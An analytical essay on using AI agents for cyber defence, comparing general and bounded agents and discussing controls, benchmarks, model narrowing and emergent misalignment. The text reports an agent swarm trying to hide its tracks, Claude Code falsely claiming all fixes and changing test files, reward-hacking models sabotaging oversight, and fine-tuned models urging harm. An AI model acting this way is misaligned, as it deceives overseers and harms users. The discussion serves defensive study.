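Attackers have no reason to respect the boundaries between a defender's services. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) expect AI agents to enter organisations through neglected components, such as embedded devices and niche web services, and then move into more sensitive systems. Skilled labour used to be scarce, so attackers saved their most careful work for valuable targets. An agent can try thousands of targets cheaply, so an attack campaign can be worthwhile even if only a few attempts succeed.

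Suppose the parser runs in a restricted process that cannot open other files on the customer's computer. The parser's scanner finds a flaw that lets a hostile file take over this process, and the report checker rates it moderate because the attacker would be confined to that process. A different scanner, responsible for the program's updater, finds that the updater installs anything that another process on the computer sends it. This flaw is also rated moderate, because an attacker would first need to control a process on the computer. Together, the two flaws let a stranger install software on a customer's computer by sending a file. The services miss this, even though each has done its job, because none of them has read both reports.

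A general agent with access to both components could notice the connection. Zhuo and colleagues think that a good security agent also needs freedom to choose its methods. They wrote in February 2026 that most security agents were workflows, in which a model uses tools within a process designed by human experts. Fixed pipelines limit these agents, which also do not improve with experience. In ordinary software repair, developers started with similar pipelines and then began training models on the task itself. Security suits this training because an exploit either works or fails, so a computer can score every attempt. Mythos Preview has since supported the case against fixed pipelines, but not the case for special training, because it was not specially trained for security work.

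Zhuo and colleagues' plan for defenders nevertheless divides the work between attacking and defensive agents. Developers would confine the attacking agents to audited copies of real systems, isolated from the public internet, and log every tool call. They would test how well each version could attack and use the result to decide where it could run. They would then turn the attacking agents' discoveries into suggested patches, tests and training for the defensive agents. The defensive agents would only detect, diagnose and repair flaws, so developers could release them safely.

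The company can similarly add a service that looks for chains of flaws across all its products. That service needs to read every flaw report and run copies of the products together in one container, but it does not need to change anything that customers use. Attack chains are therefore a strong reason not to divide information by component, but a weak reason to combine permissions. The service does create a new risk, because it may hold a complete plan for attacking the company's customers.

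### Speed

Zhuo and colleagues also warn that AI-driven failures could spread through infrastructure faster than people can respond. Suppose the company's responder takes four minutes to analyse an alert and waits six minutes for a person to approve its plan. Even if the analysis were instant, the response would take six minutes, so better AI could not double its speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Gwern uses it to argue that competition will push people out of fast processes. Hand-offs between services add less delay, because software can pass a report along in a fraction of a second, although the next model still has to read it.

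Drexler accepted in 2019 that people would have to leave some decisions to machines. In missile defence and high-speed trading, a side that waits for human decisions may lose. He called these decisions tactical and distinguished them from strategic choices, in which quality matters more than speed. People can choose a strategy slowly even if it calls for very fast responses. American nuclear strategy, for example, took decades of planning and revision, and it provides for a swift counterstrike. He added that an AI system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and that people in a hurry can quickly pick one.

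The company could decide in advance that its responder may disconnect any office laptop for an hour without approval, but needs approval to shut down the release system. A bounded service that only has permission to disconnect laptops can carry out the first part. The need for speed is a reason to take people out of some decisions, but it does not by itself favour a general agent.

A general agent has a clearer advantage when the defender has to improvise. Drexler thought that events requiring an extremely fast, large and unanticipated change of strategy would probably be rare, particularly if people had already used superintelligent advice well. But attackers try to cause such events. If an intruder takes a route through the company that nobody planned for, disconnecting laptops may not help, and a general agent may be the only defender that can devise another response in time. It could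 also do a great deal of damage in that time. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered a disastrous software failure in 2012. Firms in that business can't include many human checks, so their staff may struggle to find a fault before the losses mount.

The boundary between tactical and strategic decisions can also move. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, or on another system's execution of it. The company then has no reason to keep the executive, and it may give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. In his report, he predicts that senior people will keep their authority unless somebody forces them out, perhaps because more powerful people have stopped trusting them. Shareholders might force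 out an executive if they thought an AI system was the better manager.

People can also lose control while keeping their jobs. Gwern reports that the US Air Force has found it extremely difficult to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and sees signs that operational pressure is leading them to approve decisions without scrutiny.

### Treating the agent as a powerful insider

A company that wants a general agent's abilities can use a model trained to accept control and put controls around it in case the training fails. Microsoft has proposed both measures.

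In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*, the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and any violation of the code counts as a failure. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* adds that a model may not expand its own goals or hide its reasoning from reviewers. A model that cannot complete a task without breaking a rule must fail the task. Microsoft accepts that the code will make its systems narrower.

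These rules would cause problems in security work. A responder that gives up halfway through an attack leaves the intruder in place. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that the draft also bans offensive cyber operations. Developers who adopt such a ban will have to decide whether it covers attacking a copy of their own parser. Microsoft had not used the draft in training when it published it. It plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, but even then the code will restrain a model only as far as the training works.

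In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes controls that do not depend on the model behaving well. Companies already give employees access to important systems, even though any employee might make a mistake or be compromised. They verify each employee's identity, limit what the employee can do and log their activity. Nadella wants companies to treat AI models the same way. The controls have to be outside the model so that it cannot change them, a principle used in computer security since the 1970s. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

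Nadella also wants tamper-proof records that people can read, so that a company can reconstruct what happened without relying on the model's account. One reason to insist on such records is that, according to Reuters, a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents that hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 sometimes tried to cover its tracks. Companies can use other models to monitor the agent, but Nadella warns that they may end up with one opaque model inside an opaque orchestration layer, monitored by another opaque model.

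The comparison with employees is imperfect. An employee works at human speed and can lose a job or go to prison, while a company may run thousands of copies of a model at once. The emergency brake also depends on somebody noticing the problem in time, and it does not undo what the agent has already done. If a person stops a responder while it is reconfiguring the network, half the company may be left offline. The company would have to plan how to stop each task safely.

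In the parser example, Nadella's controls would remove many of the general agent's permissions. It could still read the code and run any program in a sealed container. But Nadella does not want any model to be responsible for verifying its own work, so the company would need an independent tester. He also wants to separate intelligence from authority, which Business Standard illustrates with a model that may recommend a transaction but not approve or execute it. So the agent could recommend a release, and a separate deployer would carry it out.

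Nadella concludes that the most trustworthy system will be the one that lets people "trust the model the least", which is close to Drexler's position. The main difference is that Nadella's controls would let one agent follow a flaw from discovery to repair without having to fit everything it learned into a report.

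## Can bounded services perform as well as general agents?

A general agent is worth the extra trust only if it does better work. Researchers have begun to measure this, but their results are easy to misread because two choices affect performance. The first is whether to use a small model trained for one security task or a large general model. The second is whether to put the model in a fixed pipeline, where a script sets each step, or run it as an agent that chooses what to read, change and test.

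These choices are independent. The company with the file parser could run a large general model in a fixed pipeline, or let a small specialised model run freely. If its services performed badly, the cause might be a weak model rather than the division of work. In that case, the company could switch to a better model without changing any permissions.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest between cyber reasoning systems, which find and patch software flaws without human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the code of all seven finalists and the organisers' records. In the final, each team's system ran unattended for about 143 hours, with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs written in C and Java.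 They based most of these on old flaws but wrote them from scratch, so that language models could not rely on memorised answers.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced 11 patches for real flaws. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. Lower success rates still circulate because DARPA first counted 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. The totals combine seven very different systems, so any single system may have done much worse.

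All the finalists combined language models with fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and records which ones crash it. A fuzzer is fast and the crashes it finds are real, but it gets stuck at checks that only very particular inputs can pass. Most teams had language models read the code and write short Python scripts to generate inputs for those checks. Most also had models pick out suspicious code and try to build a crashing input directly. When those attempts failed, they were still useful because the fuzzer could alter them further. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, only $82,000 of the teams' $359,000 in spending went to language models, and the rest went to ordinary computing.

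The top three teams disagreed about how much freedom to give the models. Team Atlanta won with many independent flaw-finders and eight patching agents, reasoning that any technique that finds something new is worth adding. Trail of Bits came second with something close to bounded services. Its engineers divided the work into small, well-defined subtasks, used language models only where conventional tools fell short, and avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Theori came third with a system that let its agents run as autonomously as possible.

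The bounded design therefore beat the most agentic one, but the teams also differed in skill, conventional tools and strategy. Scoring also affected the result, since a system earned up to six points for a patch and only two for proving a flaw existed.

### Four ways to organise patching

Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching*, made a more controlled comparison using 19 Java flaws from the challenge. They gave each system the program's source code, an input that made it crash, a set of functional tests and the code change that had introduced the flaw. A repair counted if the crash stopped and the program still passed its tests. They compared four designs:

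- In the *fixed workflow*, a script extracts the suspicious functions, asks a model for a repair, tests it and sends any failure back to the model for another try.
- The *single agent* is one model that decides when to search, edit and test, using a small set of tools made for patching.
- The *multi-agent system* has separate agents that retrieve code, diagnose the cause, plan a repair, write it, test it and reflect on failures.
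- The *general agent* is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which can write and run its own scripts to explore a program.

The researchers ran the first three designs with two general models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The table gives their success counts, and medians calculated from the successful repairs for which they list costs. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models read and write, and developers usually charge by the token.

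| Design | Model | Flaws repaired, of 19 | Median tokens | Median minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow | GPT-5 | 12 | 8,000 | 15 |
| Fixed workflow | Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 37,000 | 12 |
| Single agent | GPT-5 | 12 | 10,000 | 8 |
| Single agent | Sonnet 4.5 | 13 | 95,000 | 9 |
| Multi-agent system | GPT-5 | 13 | 92,000 | 12 |
| Multi-agent system | Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 111,000 | 8 |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 179,000 | 6 |

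Claude Code repaired the most flaws and was usually the fastest, but it used about twice as many tokens as the single agent with the same model. Its token use was predictable, though, and never exceeded about 370,000 for a repair, whereas the single agent twice used more than two million. The multi-agent system needed as few as five calls to its agents for easy flaws, but it looped on hard ones and took 60 calls for one repair.

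Claude Code was fast partly because nothing forced it to test its work thoroughly, but this also made it unreliable. It reported that it had fixed all 19 flaws. When the researchers ran the full tests, they found that in three cases the repaired program failed or Claude Code had changed the test files.

Specialised designs repaired two of the flaws that Claude Code did not. One was an infinite loop in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. The faulty code counted the colons in a server's address but restarted its search from the beginning each time, so it kept finding the same colon. All six specialised configurations repaired this flaw. Claude Code made a change, treated it as sufficient and stopped before checking it against every crashing input. The other flaw was in Tika, which extracts text from documents. The multi-agent system repaired it with GPT-5, and the single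 agent repaired it with Sonnet 4.5.

A fixed workflow cannot stop early in this way, because its script tests every patch whatever the model concludes. The company could get the same protection by putting Claude Code in the patch writer's role and keeping a separate tester. The agent could choose its own steps, with no broader permissions than any other patch writer.

Nineteen cases are too few to settle which design is best. Claude Code and the single agent with the same model had different results on seven flaws. Claude Code repaired five of these and the single agent repaired the other two. If the designs were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 45% of the time. The gap of 16 to 8 between Claude Code and the multi-agent system is much harder to explain by luck, but the multi-agent system did far better with GPT-5, so its poor result may be due more to its pairing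 with the model used here than to dividing the work.

The six specialised configurations together repaired at least 17 flaws, while Claude Code repaired 16. That is encouraging for a company that can try several designs, although six runs of Claude Code might also have repaired more than 16.

The study does not address model size, because every design used a large general model. It also tested only repair. Each system started with a crashing input and the change that caused the problem, so none had to find the bug. The researchers built their own versions of the specialised designs, and a team with more time might improve them.

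### A small model trained to find flaws

The best evidence for small specialised models comes from flaw-finding. In *VulnLLM-R*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to detect flaws in code by reasoning about what the code does. They estimate that the commercial models they compared it with are at least 30 times larger.

The researchers started with a small open model and used two larger ones, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, as teachers. Each teacher analysed every code sample eight times, and the researchers kept only the shortest reasoning that reached the right answer. Where every attempt failed, they wrote rules for avoiding the typical mistakes and asked the teachers again, which produced about 30% more usable examples. They then trained the small model on this reasoning, and afterwards on shortened versions of it.

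The small model beat both its teachers and two commercial models, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on test sets in Python, C, C++ and Java. The comparison used the F1 score, which rises when a model finds more real flaws and falls when it makes more false reports. The small model won in Java even though the researchers had not trained it on Java code.

They then tested the models on five whole projects, using the same agent framework so that only the model differed. The framework worked out which functions an attacker could reach, gave the model some of the surrounding code and let it request more. The commercial models found many flaws but also raised a very large number of false alarms. In FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 1,834 of 3,347 functions, and o3 wrongly flagged 1,057. The small model had the lowest false-positive rate of the three and found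 a comparable share of the flaws. It did worse on the web server Nginx, where some flaws depend on functions far apart in the code. Nie and colleagues suspect that the larger models already knew how Nginx works.

The scoring overstates how well the commercial models found flaws. A flaw counted as found if the model flagged any function that the official repair changed, so a model that flagged half the program would get credit for many flaws by chance. The small model also found 15 previously unknown flaws outside the benchmark, in current versions of five popular projects.

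This is good evidence that a small specialist can beat a much larger general model at one well-defined task. However, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet date from early 2025, and general models have improved greatly since then. The small model also got its skills from larger ones, learning to reason from the two teachers and to use tools from records of o3 using them. Keeping such a specialist up to date would probably require strong general models to train it.

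### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview is the strongest case for general agents, because Anthropic attributes its security skills to general improvements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a striking leap on many kinds of test. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. That goes further than Anthropic's own claim, and a model that learns from large amounts of code will be exposed to many flaws and repairs.

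In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort disputes that defenders need such a model, arguing that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, a security firm that runs its own system for finding and patching flaws. AISLE benefits commercially if customers accept his argument, just as Anthropic benefits if they believe its model is exceptional.

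Fort took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview and gave the relevant code to much cheaper models, most of them openly available. In the FreeBSD operating system, a function can copy up to 400 bytes of login data from a network message into a space with fewer than 100 bytes left. All eight models noticed this flaw. A subtler flaw in the OpenBSD operating system depends on very large numbers wrapping round to small ones. Only one model worked out the whole problem, and another worked out part of it.

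Critics in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* objected that Fort had isolated the code before giving it to the models. Mythos Preview had to find the flaw in a large program, whereas the cheap models received the right function and an explanation of where its data came from. For the OpenBSD flaw, Fort also told them to consider whether numbers could wrap around. He acknowledges that these results are an upper limit on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

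The critics also pointed to false positives. After a reader raised the question, Fort gave six of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Many of these false reports relied on an attacker supplying a negative length, which is impossible because the program stores the length as a number that cannot be negative. A model that flags both the broken and the repaired version has not correctly identified the flaw.

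AISLE then built a simple pipeline to search whole programs. Fort explains in *System Over Model* that one call to a cheap model describes each file, a second looks for flaws, and several more rounds try to disprove its findings. The models can search the rest of the code for a word or phrase, but they cannot run anything or choose where to look next.

Fort first tried the pipeline on the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. The results for GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model, show how much the process can matter. It had wrongly flagged the repaired function in all three runs of the earlier test, but did not do so in any of three runs in the pipeline. However, it missed the real flaw once, which it had not done before.

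Next, AISLE ran the pipeline on the entire FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The search took ten hours with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model. The search and all of Fort's other experiments in the article cost less than $100 in total. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one new bug. AISLE also reported another memory flaw that appeared to be about 26 years old, but FreeBSD's security team had not yet decided how serious it was.

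The pipeline also left hundreds of findings to check, even after its own attempts to disprove them. At this scale, one false alarm per hundred files would produce 350. AISLE took the 30 to 40 most promising findings and examined them with coding assistants. So the cheap model did the searching, but separating real flaws from mistakes took people and more capable tools.

Fort's results show that cheap general models in a fixed pipeline can find some serious flaws, but not that the pipeline makes up for a weaker model in general. The pipeline reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had discovered earlier, and Fort does not report that it found the subtle OpenBSD flaw. His comparison with Anthropic's work also changes both the model and the process, so the company cannot tell from it how much each one matters.

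The case for cheap models is weaker when it comes to writing exploits. Fort asked them how they would attack the FreeBSD flaw when the attack code was too large to fit in one message. Some gave plausible ideas, but none thought of Mythos Preview's solution, which was to spread the attack over 15 messages, and Fort did not test whether their ideas worked. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, describe Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks as a step-change over earlier models. They work for Anthropic, but AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, also found a step up in the model's security skills in its own tests.

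Fort argues that defenders seldom need to build complete exploits. That is true of many jobs, but a working exploit is the clearest proof that a reported flaw is real, and it shows which flaws to repair first. The company would want at least one strong model to build exploits, probably in its report checker.

### Finding and repairing in one task

Xu and colleagues tested how well agents repair flaws, and the other studies mostly tested how well they find them. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tested both together, using 920 real flaws from 139 open-source projects. In the easier version, an agent received a crashing input and had to repair the flaw. In the harder version, it received only the program and had to find a flaw, write an input that triggered it, and repair it without breaking anything. Any real flaw counted, even if it was not the one the researchers expected.

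The table gives the results for general agents, with a limit of 90 minutes and, except in the last row, $10 per task.

| Model and agent | Repair only | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 87.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 83.0% | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 84.1% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, no spending limit | 85.8% | 62.6% |

The three models repaired flaws about equally well and differed almost entirely in how well they found them. GPT-5.4 triggered a flaw in 67.9% of tasks and completed almost all of those tasks. The company should therefore worry much more about a weak scanner than about a weak patch writer. It should also check the budget before attributing poor results to the model, because Opus 4.6 improved greatly when it could spend more.

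The agent software around the model also affects performance. In an earlier round with 615 flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 10.6% of whole tasks in Claude Code but 5.4% in OpenHands, another general agent. OpenHands tended to read entire files while Claude Code searched for the relevant lines, so OpenHands used up its budget and working memory sooner.

Some outside structure helped even these free-running agents. When Opus 4.5 failed, the researchers started a new run with a summary of the first attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong, which raised its success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. Without this feedback, the agents mostly failed again in the same way. An orchestrator could easily do this, since it only has to collect the test results and start a new run.

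Shi and colleagues also found agents that claimed success without checking, and a few patches that blocked the crash but left the underlying fault in place. Their automatic scoring accepted those patches. The experiment did not include fixed pipelines, so it shows which stage is hardest but not which design handles it best. It also covers only memory flaws in C and C++, where a crash makes success easy to recognise.

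### Defending a live network

Fighting an intruder requires faster work than repairing code. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) set AI defenders against an AI attacker on simulated networks. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller security model that organisations can run on their own computers. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini.

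The first experiments used networks of 6 and 30 machines and gave the attacker an hour for each attack. Without a defender, the attacker captured all 6 flags hidden on the small network and 20 of the 30 on the large one. A defender on a single machine helped only a little, because the attacker found another way in. The researchers then defended every machine, either by giving each its own defender that could change only that machine, or by using one central defender with full control of them all. Under both arrangements, the attacker captured no flags on either network, whichever model was the defender.

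Thirty defenders with narrow permissions protected the large network as well as one defender with broad permissions did, which is encouraging for a company that wants to divide permissions. With Opus 4.6, the thirty defenders together cost $63 and the single defender cost $1.31, but with alias2-mini both setups cost about $2.

The task was unusually easy, though. On the large network, the defenders set every machine to refuse incoming connections, which made the servers unreachable. The score counted only stolen flags, not whether the network still worked. A real company could not protect its web shop this way, because customers need to reach it.

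Two more realistic exercises showed a bigger difference between the models. The first simulated a technology company's network with about 20 machines. Both defenders had a 30-minute head start and administrative passwords for the whole network.

| Defender | Machines lost | Length of attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 hours 9 minutes |
| alias2-mini | 11 | 4 hours 45 minutes |

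The small model noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But the small model never changed the passwords the attacker was relying on, and after four hours it locked itself out of its own machine by turning off password logins before setting up another way to log in.

Opus 4.6 changed the passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker used it to log in and found a new administrator password in a record of the defender's commands. A stronger model slowed the attack a great deal but still missed a connection between two systems.

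In the second exercise, the attacker captured nothing against either defender. Opus 4.6 detected the attack and blocked it within 48 minutes. The small model put firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones it was meant to protect, and it watched the wrong part of the network. The attacker was still kept out by strong passwords and limits on login attempts that were already in place before the exercise.

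These are individual contests, so luck could have changed the outcome of any of them. The researchers also wrote the instructions for Opus 4.6 and did not adapt them for the small model. In both exercises the defenders were free-running agents with broad permissions. The results suggest that a difficult response needs a strong model, but they do not show that the model needs all those permissions.

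### Where a gap would matter

All the models in these comparisons are older than GPT-6 Cyber, so the exact scores will soon be out of date. The company's main concern is whether an attacker with a general agent can exploit a particular weakness before the company compensates for it.

**Finding flaws.** A performance gap is most dangerous in finding flaws, because an attacker needs only one that the company has missed. Suppose the parser has 20 flaws, of which the attacker's agent can find 12 and the company's scanner 10. If both find the easiest ones first, the attacker will have two that the company missed. If they find flaws at random, the attacker will have about six. The company therefore needs a scanner that is strong and varied enough to find the flaws that others find. It could run a capable general agent in a sealed container and add cheap scans of every file. None of these studies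 tests the same strong model as both a general agent and a fixed pipeline for finding flaws, so they don't show how much performance a fixed pipeline would lose.

Small models can do some of the work of checking reports, but a checker that only reads code is likely to raise many false alarms. These mainly waste the company's time. Wrongly rejecting a true report is worse, because the flaw stays open. Running the crashing input on a copy of the parser settles many cases, whichever model is in use. Checking reports is a good job for a bounded service, with a strong model for those that are hard to reproduce.

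**Writing patches.** The general agent's lead in repair is small and uncertain, and the company can retry a failed repair with a different design. A few minutes' difference in speed hardly matters when testing and installing an update take days. Shallow patches are a bigger concern, since an attacker's agent can study the update and look for another way to reach the same fault. Critics of the kind Drexler proposed could look for such patches before release. Withholding private tests from the patch writer may also make its patches less accurate, but these studies did not measure that effect.

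Fast patching also has limits. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) cites an analysis of 3,549 flaws paired with known exploits, in which the median time between public disclosure and an exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. The sample excludes flaws that nobody exploits, and Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops defensive agents. But if attackers often have an exploit by the day of disclosure, the company gains more by finding flaws first than by repairing each one minutes faster.

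**Watching for intruders.** The evidence here is thin. The small model raised the alarm much sooner in one exercise and watched the wrong network in the other. A monitor needs only read access, so the company could run a small and a large model side by side and investigate whatever either reports.

**Responding to intruders.** A weak model could do the company more damage in a single day here than in any other task. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated network attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and another, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A responder is more likely to have to improvise against attackers this capable.

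The company can depend less on improvisation. According to *Help Net Security's Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, AISI found in April 2026 that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. Before an attack, bounded services can replace factory passwords, limit login attempts and close unused connections. During an attack, a strong model could read records from the whole network and direct separate responders, each able to change only one machine. That arrangement would have given Opus 4.6 a chance to notice the exposed passwords, but nobody has tested it on a network that also had to stay available for normal business.

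## Can an AI component be made narrow and stay narrow?

A company that gives each of thirty responders control of one machine is counting on every responder to stay limited to that machine. All the benefits of dividing the work depend on such limits. Developers try to limit what a component knows, how it behaves in its task and what it can access, with very uneven success.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

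Developers have four main ways to keep an ability out of a model. They can leave the relevant material out of the training data. They can train a small model to imitate a large one on a single task, which is called *distillation*. They can *prune* a finished model by deleting the parts its task does not need. Or they can train the model further to destroy the ability, which is called *unlearning*.

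Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, left out material on cyberattacks when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, a general language model it released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the new model still gained 48 points. The filtering probably didn't prevent more of this gain because attacks rely mostly on ordinary programming skills, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model much less useful to programmers. However, the filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, and a harder test might have shown a larger loss.

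Filtering may work better where dangerous knowledge overlaps less with useful knowledge. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering was effective and selective in AI models of proteins. However, the effect might not survive *fine-tuning* (further training on a smaller set of examples). This is a serious weakness in an open model. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Moonshot's weights became public in November, so anyone with enough computing power can try to train the missing material back in. The company with the file parser might even do this by accident if it fine-tuned the model on its own archive of flaw reports and exploits.

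Distillation looks more selective, because the developer chooses which of the teacher's answers the student learns from. Nie and colleagues trained their small flaw-finding model this way, but their student started as a general language model and presumably kept much of what it knew.

A student can also pick up traits that aren't visible in the teacher's answers. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers took a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and had it produce sequences of numbers. They discarded any sequence containing a number with sinister associations, such as 666. Training a student on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. The student acquired a tendency rather than a skill, but a developer inspecting its training data would have seen only harmless numbers.

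### How networks store skills

Pruning and unlearning work well only if the unwanted skill is separate from the wanted one inside the network. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested this in small artificial networks and then in a language model.

The researchers first asked whether a developer could avoid the problem by training a narrow network from scratch. They gave networks a string of 64 zeros and ones and trained them to determine whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. The task had four easy versions, each using four positions, and a hard version using all sixteen. A few extra digits indicated which version to solve. Of 40 networks trained on all five versions together, 27 learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples. None of another 40 trained on the hard version alone had learned it after two billion.

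The easy versions help because a network can solve each group of four first and then combine the four answers. Without them, it has to discover a rule about sixteen digits at once. Finding flaws in a parser may be similar. A model that has seen only subtle memory flaws might never learn to recognise them, while one that has also learned what loops, counters and file formats do could build on that knowledge. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their task is contrived and that developers can train a self-driving car without teaching it to read. But where skills build on one another, a developer has to train broadly first and narrow the model afterwards.

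The researchers then tried this narrowing on networks that had learned two unrelated families of skills. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much this affected the skill they wanted to keep, and deleted the neurons that mattered least. They pruned as heavily as they could while still being able to restore the wanted skill with a little more training. Often, the same amount of training on the unwanted skill partly restored it too. The result depended on the random numbers each network started from, and in some networks the unwanted skill was permanently lost.

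They got better results by first training the network to minimise a different total:

error on the wanted skill + *λ* × combined size of every neuron's weights

The size of a neuron's weights is the square root of the sum of their squares, and *λ* sets how strongly training penalizes that size. The penalty pushes all of a neuron's weights to zero unless the neuron helps with the wanted skill. After this training, the researchers could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The penalty works much like the price on resources in Drexler's argument, and in this tiny network it had the effect he predicted.

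The study does not show whether the same would happen in a language model. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, to specialise it in Python code. For a given size and amount of data, pruning followed by more training produced a better Python model than distillation or training from scratch. But they did not test what else the pruned model could do. They also found that deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed least important for Python, which suggests that the model has no separate set of Python neurons.

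Pruning is a good way to make a model smaller, but it may not make the model narrow. Michaud and colleagues think that whether developers can build strong narrow systems depends on what makes general models intelligent. If a model has learned many separate skills, developers should be able to copy out the ones they need. If its abilities all come from one general method of reasoning, a narrow system may never be as strong as a general one.

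Drexler claimed that a component would lack abilities far from its task. That is still plausible for a small model trained under tight size limits, but most services now run on general models that nobody has narrowed. Moonshot's experience also suggests that the abilities defenders worry about most are too close to the task to filter out cleanly.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model for one task can change how it behaves on others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asked for Python code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. The examples contained nothing about violence or politics, yet some of the model's answers on other subjects were malicious. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, recount that it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out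 humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

The best-known rate, about 20%, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*). The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was.

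*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in the original experiment's controls, the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but presented as educational. The effect therefore seems to have come from training the model to give insecure code to people who had not asked for it, and the insecure code alone was probably not enough to cause it.

This distinction suggests that the parser company's scanner is at lower risk, because it learns from code labelled as flawed, which is much closer to the educational examples. A patch writer is at greater risk because its training data might include repairs with flaws nobody noticed.

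OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and looked for its cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They got similar results by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model that was associated with toxic characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made the bad behaviour rarer. Training on insecure code therefore seems to make the model act more like the sort of character who would write it.

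Wang and colleagues also trained models by reward instead of by example. Rewarding wrong answers again produced broad misalignment. Models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they showed more deception and sabotage of oversight. Zhuo and colleagues suggest training security agents on automatically scored exploits, but if an agent can get a high score by cheating, this training may also make it more likely to resist supervision.

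Later research shows that the effect is less general than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models were generally more susceptible. The misalignment also appeared late in training, after the affected models had learned an average of 93% of the task, so developers could avoid most of it by stopping early.

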